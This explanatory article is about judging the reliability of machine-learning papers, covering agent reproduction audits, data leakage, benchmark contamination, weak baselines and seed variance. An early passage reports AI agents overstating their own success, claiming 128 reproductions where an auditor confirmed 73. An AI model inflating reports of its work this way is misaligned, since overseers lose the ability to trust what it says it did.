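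Most of these failures are not evidence against the papers, because the agent made a mistake in 224 of the 400 attempts. For instance, it ran a different experiment, measured the wrong file or copied a number that came with the code. Only the 76 faithful attempts that missed their target could count against a paper. In 37 of the 76, the agent had to train the model itself, so an unlucky random seed may well explain the miss. In another 24 it had the authors' own trained model, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Those 24 attempts would be a good place to start looking for wrong results among the 100 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues did find faults on the authors' side for seven papers, where the released files gave a setting that differed from the one in the paper.

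The rates also don't measure what the strongest AI models can do, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. They note that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun code from papers already known to be reproducible. The four agents' own reports were also weak evidence of success. The agents claimed 128 successes, but the auditor, another language model, confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 and got credit for 10. Three human graders scored the attempts without seeing the auditor's scores and agreed with it fairly well (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

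Like the Norwegian study, RECLAIM doesn't isolate the effect of code, because papers without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. A controlled comparison would involve giving an agent the same paper twice, once with its code and once without.

### What is behind the link

An agent can also compare the code with the paper without trying to reproduce the result. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built a system called AuditOwl to do this and applied it to 100 randomly chosen experimental papers. It looks for the code behind each reported result and lists discrepancies, then tries to refute them in a second pass.

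The system could retrieve code for 87 papers. It found code that produces every result it traced for only 8% of papers. It listed 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most involved missing code or differences between what a paper describes and what its code does.

Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many problems the system missed or how many of the discrepancies would change a conclusion. A table without a script is harder to check, but its numbers may still be correct.

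When 87 papers in 100 have code, a code link alone doesn't help a reader much in deciding which to trust. Complete code is much rarer and so might be more informative, but nobody has tested whether the results of the 8% of papers that have it are more reliable. Finding a discrepancy isn't very informative either, since the typical paper has seven. A more useful check is to choose the paper's most important table and look for the script that produces it.

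Organizers can also run such an audit before publication. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), agents checked the code behind 74 figures and 59 tables. Ten papers had unresolved issues and went back to their authors for clarification or revision, then through a second round of checks. Human reviewers judged that every plot the agents produced within budget was a good match. A code link from a venue that does this is probably worth more than one nobody has opened, though that too is a guess.

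### From 28% to 64%, by inference

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read all 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. About 92% of the papers were experimental. Of these, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, the share using open datasets rose from 68% to 91%, and the share with both rose from 11% to 64%.

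Four of the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists during this period, and the fifth introduced an optional statement. The researchers compared trends before and after the change for seven kinds of documentation at each conference. Improvement sped up in 15 of the 35 cases, slightly fewer than half. Only the description of hardware consistently improved faster. This is a fairly crude test, since some conferences had only two or three years of data after the change and the use of open datasets had little room to rise. But sharing was clearly increasing before any of the conferences required authors to fill in a checklist.

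The paper's most quotable result is that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%. Nobody reran anything to get these numbers. They come from the Norwegian study's two success rates:

estimated rate = 0.86 × share with code and data + 0.33 × share with data only.

The estimate for 2024 is 0.86 × 0.64 + 0.33 × 0.27 ≈ 0.64, and for 2014 it is 0.86 × 0.11 + 0.33 × 0.57 ≈ 0.28. Coakley and colleagues say that they inferred the rates and that the estimate is highly uncertain.

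The formula's estimates are very uncertain. The 86% comes from seven papers and has a 95% interval of 49% to 97%. The 33% comes from 15 papers and has an interval of 15% to 58%. Using both lower ends in the formula gives 35% for 2024, and using both upper ends gives 78%. The formula also counts every paper with private data as irreproducible. If only papers with open data are counted, the estimate rises from about 42% to 70%, a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest.

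A more serious problem is the assumption that code released in 2024 is as useful as the code behind seven famous papers from 2012 to 2016. Gundersen's team searched for the older code by hand and made sure they could read it. Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as having open code if its text mentioned a link, without checking where the link led.

Hicsonmez and colleagues checked whether code links in papers from several computer vision and machine learning conferences led to training code. At one conference, the share of papers with a code link rose from 62% to 69% between the first and last editions they counted, while the share with training code available fell from 40% to 35%. In the last edition, only about half of the papers with a link had training code available. If the same were true of the 2024 papers, and the linked papers without training code did no better than papers with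 data only, the formula would give about 47% instead of 64%.

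## Data splits: machine-learning forecasts of civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, examined twelve papers on forecasting civil war that came with complete code and data. They read the code, redid the analyses, and found that leakage had inflated the scores in four. Only those four claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Correcting the errors removed all or nearly all of that advantage.

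Political scientists had mostly used logistic regression to explain past civil wars. It gives each variable, such as national income, a single weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Starting in 2016, papers in leading journals reported that two newer methods, random forests and AdaBoost, were much better at predicting civil wars. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. AdaBoost builds its trees one after another, giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

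Three of the four papers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The scores below come from the preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022). Each cell lists the complex model's score first and the best logistic regression's score second.

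| Paper | Measure | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | AUC | 0.94 against 0.90 | 0.64 against 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | AUC | 0.91 against 0.77 | 0.75 against 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | AUC | 0.94 against 0.80 | 0.82 against 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (2019) | Accuracy | 99.0% against 98.7% | 97.4% against 97.2% |

### One error in three papers

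Muchlinski and colleagues tested a random forest on a separate dataset from after 2000. More than 95% of the values in that dataset were missing, which the paper didn't mention, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. The researchers filled the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values from the rest of the data, and ran it on the training and test data together. The imputation program also used the outcome column, so the values it filled in for a test case could depend on whether that case was a war.

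Two published critiques of the paper missed this error, and it remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply. Wang, one of the critics, had the same fault in his own analysis. Like Colaresi and Mahmood, he had taken the training data that Muchlinski's team had already imputed and split it into new training and test sets, so the imputed values carried information about the outcomes on both sides of the split. The shared file also recorded peace in 777 rows where the original dataset didn't say whether a war had begun.

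Kapoor and Narayanan use one variable, the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy, to show how this helped the forest. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the imputed values fell into separate clusters. A forest can learn that a narrow range of values means peace, whereas logistic regression can only learn that risk rises or falls as the variable increases, so the clusters helped it less.

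They also simulated the problem with 1,000 cases of war and 1,000 of peace, using one variable whose average was one standard deviation higher for war. No method can classify such data with more than about 69% accuracy. They deleted some of the values at random, imputed them as Muchlinski's team had, and trained a random forest. Its test accuracy rose as they deleted more values, although losing data can only make legitimate prediction harder.

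### The fourth paper and a forgotten baseline

Kaufman and colleagues included civil war as one application in a paper on forecasting US Supreme Court decisions. Their variables included the number of civil wars in progress and the estimated duration of the war, which largely reveal whether a country is at war. They compared their models with a baseline that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. Predicting that each country will repeat last year's outcome is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models is more accurate than that.

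### How firm the corrections are

The corrected scores are imprecise. Muchlinski's test set had only 19 outbreaks of war among 896 cases, so an AUC of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.07, and logistic regression's lead in the corrected results is weak evidence that it forecasts better. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a test set with 95% of its values missing is poor however researchers fill in the gaps. They also had to switch imputation programs, because the original one can't handle a variable with no values.

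To recheck the results of Colaresi and Mahmood and of Wang, they kept the original program but ran it separately on the training and test data. Some leakage may remain because that program uses the outcome column. But this kind of leakage favours complex models, so removing the rest would probably weaken the original claims further. Splitting the data by date, which is fairer, also weakens Wang's claim. With training data from before 1988 and test data from later years, AdaBoost falls to 0.77, while the best logistic regression scores 0.80.

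The preprint states that nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. That is probably true, but a reader could still have been suspicious. All four papers that claimed an advantage for complex models had leakage, and Kapoor and Narayanan found none in the other eight. If errors had occurred in four of the twelve papers at random, the chance of their being in exactly those four would be 1 in 495. Kapoor and Narayanan may have searched those four harder, and twelve papers in one field is a small sample. Still, a large gain over a simple method on a problem as hard as predicting war was the best warning sign available.

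Missing error bars were another visible problem, though not a sign of leakage. Nine of the twelve papers compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty. One of the papers without leakage reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC.

### 97% accuracy from coin flips

Leakage can produce an impressive score even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a researcher labels each of 40 patients ill or healthy by flipping a coin, then generates 10,000 yes-or-no variables for each patient the same way. No model can do better than 50% accuracy on new patients.

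The researcher looks at all 40 patients and keeps the variables that match the label in at least 30 of them. A coin-flip variable passes with probability

[C(40,30) + C(40,31) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0011,

where C(40,30) is the number of ways to choose 30 patients out of 40. About 11 of the 10,000 variables pass, and on average these match 76% of the labels.

Only now does the researcher set aside 20 patients as a test set. The selection treated all 40 alike, so the 11 variables match about 76% of the test labels as well. The model predicts whatever most of the 11 indicate, and it is wrong about a test patient only if at least six of them are wrong:

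Σ C(11,*k*) × 0.24ᵏ × 0.76¹¹⁻ᵏ for *k* = 6 to 11 ≈ 0.03.

The expected test accuracy is 97%. It would have been 50% if the researcher had split the patients first and selected variables using only the 20 in the training set. The order of these two steps accounts for the entire difference, and a paper may describe it in half a sentence or not at all.

### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. In the first four in the table below, training and test data aren't kept properly separate. In the fifth, the model is given an input it shouldn't have, and in the last three, the test data don't match the claim. The right-hand column suggests what to look for in a paper's text.

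| Type | Example | What a reader can look for |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers score a model on its own training data | An accuracy figure with no mention of held-out data |
| Preprocessing before the split | Joint imputation in the civil war papers | Imputing, scaling or balancing "the full dataset", or doing so before the split |
| Selecting variables before the split | The coin flips | Far more candidate variables than cases, and a shortlist that comes before the split |
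| Duplicates | The same record in training and test data | Data merged from several sources, with no step for removing copies |
| Variables that stand in for the answer | Blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure | Any variable that nobody would know at the time of prediction |
| Test data from before the training data | Shuffled years in a forecasting study | A claim about the future with a random split |
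| Related cases on both sides | Tissue images from one patient in both sets | More images than patients, and a split by image |
| Unrepresentative test data | An autism study that left out borderline cases | Exclusions that remove the hard cases, or one hospital and a claim about all of them |

Most of these signs are ambiguous because papers tend to describe data preparation briefly. A paper that doesn't mention duplicates may have none in its data. Stand-in variables are easier to judge, since someone who knows the subject can check when each listed input would be available. A random split in a forecasting paper is also easy to spot, although shuffled years distorted the results of the civil war papers much less than imputation did.

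It is debatable whether the last type, unrepresentative test data, counts as leakage. Earlier writers didn't count it, and one could equally call it a failure to generalize. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also creates misleading associations and inflated scores. A reader who prefers the narrower definition would count somewhat fewer affected papers.

### From 294 papers to 648

Leakage also occurs outside civil war research. In their 2023 article, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, in which other researchers had found leakage in 294 papers. The total in the preprint was 329. The drop seems to come mainly from two reviews, in radiology and computer security, for which Kapoor and Narayanan had originally counted every paper reviewed as affected.

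Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* has the latest tally, from May 2024. It lists 41 reviews in 30 fields and 648 affected papers, 156 of which come from a single review of legal research. Lyon (2024), in a Princeton news item from the same month, *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*, mentions "thousands of erroneous papers". That figure is an extrapolation, but it may well be right, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, and nobody has reviewed most fields.

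Twenty of the listed reviews give the number of papers they examined, and together they found problems in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. These counts don't provide a base rate, because people tend to review a literature when they already suspect trouble, and the share ranges from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in two others. An affected paper may still be right, since leakage removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

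Readers can't rely much on a paper's reputation to rule out leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered leakage in it. The four civil war papers all appeared in top-ten journals in their field.

### Test questions that a language model has memorized

Contamination is hard to rule out when a model learns from huge collections of web text. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for it without access to the training data by giving models the first 60% of a mathematics question and checking whether the models wrote the rest word for word. The models included Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta.

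| Benchmark | Questions | Completed exactly by Qwen | Completed exactly by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", from which nobody could work out the rest of the question or its answer. The model supplied both, including the correct answer, 7.

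The two AIME rows are a useful comparison because they come from the same contest in consecutive years, one before Qwen2.5's release and one after. Each has only 30 questions, so they would be weak evidence alone, but they agree with the larger benchmarks. Minerva Math is an exception, because Qwen completed almost none of its questions even though the benchmark dates from 2022. A benchmark older than a model is therefore not always contaminated.

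The test shows that Qwen had memorized many questions. Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen, and concluded from training experiments on them that Qwen was stronger at mathematics than Llama. Qwen's MATH-500 score therefore reflects both skill and memory, in unknown proportions. This makes small gains on the benchmark hard to interpret, including those that some researchers reported after training Qwen with random rewards.

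Readers usually can't run the completion test while reading a paper, but they can compare the dates of the model and the test questions. A gain is more convincing if the paper also reports results on questions newer than the model, or on a second family of models. Wu and colleagues recommend both.

### Why released code doesn't prevent leakage

Rerunning a paper's code can confirm its reported results, but it also repeats any mistakes in the code. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses of Colaresi and Mahmood and of Wang, and reproduced every published AUC to two decimal places.

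Writing new code doesn't necessarily remove leakage either. Colaresi and Mahmood proposed their own model, but they used the shared dataset and inherited its leakage, so open data helped spread the error. Contamination is even harder to remove, because the model has memorized the questions and any correct evaluation program will produce the same inflated score.

Released code lets readers find leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan found fifteen civil war papers that met their other criteria, but they couldn't check three of them because the code or data were incomplete. Reading code also takes time and expertise, and in this case both the critics and the authors had gone back to the analysis without noticing the leakage.

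### What REFORMS asks authors to disclose

A checklist can give some of this information to readers who won't open the code. *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, lists 32 items that authors should report when they use machine learning in a scientific study. Three items deal directly with leakage. Authors have to explain how they made sure that preprocessing and modelling used only training data, how they handled duplicates and related cases, and why each variable is legitimate for the task.

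Other items would have exposed the civil war errors indirectly. Under REFORMS, authors should report the percentage of missing data for each outcome, and a reader who saw "95%" would hardly have trusted the test set. They should also list every transformation of the data in order, which would show whether imputation came before the split. Readers would have seen the 19 wars too, because authors should give the number of cases of each outcome in the training and test sets. If some patients appear more than once in a dataset, authors should report the number of patients as well as rows.

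The checklist only works if authors know what they did and describe it accurately. An author who thinks it is harmless to impute the training and test data together might say so, which would let a reader catch the error, or might write only that the test set was separate. Kapoor and Narayanan applied an earlier 21-question version, their "model info sheet", to the four civil war papers and concluded that it would have revealed every error. But they already knew the errors, so this doesn't show how the original authors would have answered. They also acknowledge that a wrong answer can give false assurance, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Specific answers are therefore more useful than general ones. A reader can check "We estimated missing values from the years before 1988 only" against the code, but can't do the same with "we took care to avoid leakage".

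## Baselines and random seeds: reinforcement learning for reasoning models

A weak baseline or a lucky run can produce a misleading gain even when the test set is clean. Both affected many papers in 2025 on training small language models to solve mathematics problems.

The papers used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model's rewarded behaviour more likely. The model writes several solutions to each question, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The most common algorithm, GRPO, makes solutions that score above the average for that question more likely and those below it less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with its R1 model in January 2025, and researchers soon proposed many variants.

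In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

### One question is 3.3 points

Many of these papers also reported scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 questions a year. One question is worth 100/30, or about 3.3 points. If a model has probability *p* of answering such a question correctly, the standard error of its score on *n* questions is

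√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model scores 50% on a 30-question benchmark, the standard error is √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 points. The model could easily have scored 40% or 60% on another 30 questions of the same difficulty. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, the standard error at the same accuracy is 2.2 points.

The formula accounts for chance in which questions the contest contained. Scores vary less when researchers repeat a test on the same 30 questions, because a model gets some of them right nearly every time and others almost never. The scores still vary because language models choose their words partly at random.

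In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary with the random seed by testing nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on AMC 2023, a set of 40 contest questions. They describe variations of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but no standard deviation in their main results is above 9, so these figures are probably gaps between the best and worst runs.

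One of the models, a small one that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs. The standard deviation across those runs was 4.8 points, whereas the formula gives 8.3. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.8 ≈ 6.8 points, so two runs of the same model can easily differ by two questions. Comparing averages of ten runs each lowers this standard deviation to about 2.1 points. But the extra runs use the same questions, so a gain on AIME 2024 may still not appear in another year's contest.

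Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8 points.

### Which gains survived a common test

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions, using the best settings for each model. They ran each one ten times on the small benchmarks and three times on the larger ones. The table lists some of the average scores, in percent, with the starting model in the first row of each group.

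| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

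Six of the retested recipes started from a distilled R1 model and aimed at higher accuracy. Only DeepScaleR produced robust gains across the benchmarks. Gains of 10 to 15 points had been reported for Open-RS on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement.

These verdicts are somewhat strict. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors if variation between runs is the only source of uncertainty, yet Hochlehnert and colleagues count it as no significant improvement. They may well be right, because the gain shrinks to 1.7 points on AIME 2025, and with so many models and benchmarks, one gain of 2.6 standard errors by luck wouldn't be very surprising.

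Models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, far more than chance would explain. But Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which was trained differently, scored even higher. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 AIME contest but lost about one on the 2025 contest. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, and memorization may have contributed, since Qwen's models had seen some of the 2024 questions.

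The Open Reasoner Zero recipe also held up. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it beat the instruction-tuned model on every benchmark, although their table shows it 3.3 points behind on one of the six. They also write in a caption that reinforcement learning brings no meaningful gains, which is too strong for their data. Reinforcement learning brought large gains to models without much earlier tuning, but small or doubtful ones to models that were already good at reasoning.

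### Random rewards that raise Qwen's scores

A real improvement in the score can still be poor evidence that a training recipe works. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including some that should have taught it nothing. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
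| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin-flip figure was originally 15.8 points, in the first release. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, described that release in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Either figure would have been a respectable result for a new method.

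Shao and colleagues repeated the training on Meta's Llama models and on OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Rewarding answers at random or rewarding wrong answers almost never helped these models and sometimes made them worse. OLMo improved significantly only when training rewarded correct answers.

Suppose a researcher invents a reward, tests it only on Qwen and reports a gain of 20 points. Assigning rewards by coin flip can produce the same gain, so the result is about as likely with a useless reward as with a good one. More seeds and test questions would make the estimate more precise but would not solve this problem. Shao and colleagues list many papers that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen. They tried two of the published recipes, one of which trains on a single example, on other model families and mostly found no gain.

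The difference between the rewards was clearer on newer questions. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### How a coin flip could help

Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are right, so their effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often writes Python code in its solutions, even though it can't run the code. Its solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions without code, and training with random rewards raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%.

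This can't be the whole explanation. If those two accuracies stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would score 60.9%, but the model trained on coin flips reached 70.8%.

In the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a word. The limit is proportional to the word's current probability. With a 20% limit, a word at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while a word at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Behaviors that are already common in the model's output can therefore increase more than rare ones.

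Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They argue that clipping gives no useful learning signal by itself, and they report similar gains from random rewards in Llama models. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues blame the choice of algorithm. On a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was already more likely, while an older algorithm behaved as expected.

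*Probe with Participation Trophies*, a retest from October 2026, gave two versions of OLMo-2 the same solutions and the same random rewards. One version gained more on average, so the quality of the solutions can't fully explain the effect. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute such conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task.

If Chen and colleagues are right about Llama, testing a second model family is a weaker safeguard than it seemed. A better control is to train the same model with random rewards and report how much the new method adds beyond that. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends both testing a second family and comparing against random rewards. Model families can still behave differently, though. In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions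 still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals, while a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

### Starting scores that were too low

In a 2025 online analysis of seven popular papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores the papers reported for models before training with scores from outside sources, such as Qwen's releases and the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues. They found that most of the papers had understated the starting scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than outside sources had reported for the same model before training.

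The table makes this comparison for three MATH-500 results. The outside scores come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Result | Reported before | Reported after | Outside score before | Reported gain | Gain over outside score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 70.8 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| One example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 79.2 | 64.3 | 28.2 | 14.9 |
| One example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 73.6 | 51.7 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

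The last column is a rough guide, because it subtracts one group's measurement from another's. A test that gives the untrained model a higher score might do the same for the trained model, and the true gain would then be larger than the column shows. A fair comparison tests both models in the same way, which requires the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues asked authors to publish those weights, together with the model's individual answers.

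A better prompt, a longer output limit or a better program for reading answers can raise a model's score without any training. If reinforcement learning produces the same gain, it may only have taught the model to cope with the test's setup. This argument doesn't depend on the exact size of the gain.

Wang and colleagues had partly tested this. In an appendix, they rewarded the 1.5B model for giving an answer in the required format, right or wrong, and it reached 65.0%. That leaves only 8.6 points of the 37.6-point gain to attribute to the single example. The preprint's abstract didn't mention this number, but the version published at NeurIPS 2025 gives it beside the headline gain. They also found that putting the example and a solution in the 7B model's prompt, without any training, raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4%.

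Wang and colleagues had another language model look for correct answers anywhere in the text, and the starting score was still 35.8%, so the format result doesn't mean that the model already had the right answers and put them in the wrong place. They suggest repetition as the cause instead, because about 40% of the 1.5B model's responses ended in it and may never have reached an answer.

Their appendix contains two smaller problems that a reader could have spotted. They saved the model every 20 training steps and reported the version with the best average on the test benchmarks, but the starting model had no such selection. They also stored the trained models in a more precise number format, and storing the starting model that way raised its score from 36.0% to 39.6%. Both problems favour the trained model, though neither comes close to explaining the whole gain.

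*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind *Spurious Rewards*, also responds to the confusion over starting scores. It reports that the team's results held with several prompts, and that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. That would put the score at about 69%, nearly as high as after training with random rewards. These results support the team's measurements but also the critics' case, since they show how much of such a gain is available without training.

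### The same mistake in recommender systems

Weak baselines had misled researchers before. In the study of recommendation systems that Raff cites, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019), older methods beat most of the neural ones. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural systems. All 12 came from prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018.

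Some of the winners were nearest-neighbour methods, which can be as simple as recommending whatever similar users liked. If researchers compare each neural method only with the previous year's neural methods, they can report progress for years without beating a well-tuned simple method. A baseline's age or simplicity is therefore no reason to leave it out.

### Lucky training runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested each published model many times, but each model came from a single training run. Repeated testing gives a more precise estimate of that model's performance, but it can't show whether the training run was lucky.

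In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), one training run of a model that operates websites beat the baseline by 5.1 points. But over six runs with different seeds, the average was 49.7%, compared with 49.1% for the baseline. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three training runs that differed only in their seed varied by 7.7 points in accuracy, more than the largest effect of any change to the data or recipe, which was 6.3 points.

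How many training runs a claim needs depends on the size of the gain. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the standard formula is

runs per method ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / gain)².

*What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Almost nobody can do 99 runs. Many small improvements in this literature may be real, but the papers reporting them haven't shown it.

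Large gains are much easier to confirm than small ones. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with a tuned baseline that trains a model on its own successful solutions. Using the same problems and three seeds, GRPO was 8 to 11 points more accurate on a 300-question test. Its answers hit the length limit fairly often, which probably lowered its score.

Small gains can pass a significance test and still mean little. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) reports results for a small Qwen model trained with three seeds. On AIME 2024, its gain over GRPO was statistically significant but only 0.79 points, about a quarter of a question. On AIME 2025, the gain was 0.12 points and not significant. The significance test accounts for differences between training runs, but it doesn't show whether the method would help on 30 other questions.

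### What to check

The most useful check is to compare the paper's score for the starting model with one published elsewhere, because the errors here were about 15 points and could be found without running anything. The model developer's release is one source, but an independent retest is usually better. On a 500-question benchmark, a gap of 10 points or more between the paper's score and the outside one is too large to be chance. It may come from something harmless, such as a different prompt or a different version of the benchmark, but the authors should be able to explain it.

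Readers should then check, usually in the appendix, that the baseline was treated as well as the new method. Its prompts, temperature, output length and answer checking need the same care, and if the paper reports the best of several versions of the new method, it should do the same for the baseline. Using identical settings isn't always enough, because a prompt that suits the trained model may be a bad one for the starting model.

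The meaning of a reported spread depends on what the authors repeated. An average over 32 answers per question reduces the noise in testing but still describes one training run. Conference checklists can help readers find out whether training was repeated. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) answers "No" to the checklist question about error bars and explains that training was too expensive to repeat. It points instead to gains across several models and algorithms. These gains are reasonable evidence if the paper reports every combination tried, since a useless method would win all of five independent comparisons only about 3% of the time.

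Those comparisons are much less independent if every model is from the Qwen family. A paper deserves more confidence if it reports gains on several model families, and beats random rewards on each, than if it reports a bigger improvement on Qwen alone.

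## Internal consistency: the min-p sampling paper

Readers can find some faults by comparing one part of a paper with another, without an outside score or rerunning the experiments. *Turning Up the Heat*, by Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), is a well-documented case. It introduced min-p, a rule for choosing a language model's next word. Reviewers at ICLR 2025, one of the field's main conferences, rated the paper very highly. Critics then found that several claims didn't match the paper's own tables or data, and the authors have since corrected some of them.

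### How min-p chooses a word

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, these are tokens, some of which are only parts of words.) A rule called a sampler removes some of the words, and the program picks one of the rest at random in proportion to their probabilities. Basic sampling removes nothing. Top-p, a common alternative, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%. Min-p removes every word whose probability is below

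threshold = *p*_base × probability of the most likely word,

where the user chooses *p*_base, usually 0.05 or 0.1.

Suppose a model with a four-word vocabulary has to continue a sentence. The table uses a *p*_base of 0.1 and a top-p total of 90%.

| Next word | When the model is confident | When the model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 85% | 40% |
| rug | 6% | 30% |
| sofa | 5% | 21% |
| roof | 4% | 9% |
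| **Min-p keeps** | mat (threshold 8.5%) | all four (threshold 4%) |
| **Top-p keeps** | mat, rug | mat, rug, sofa |

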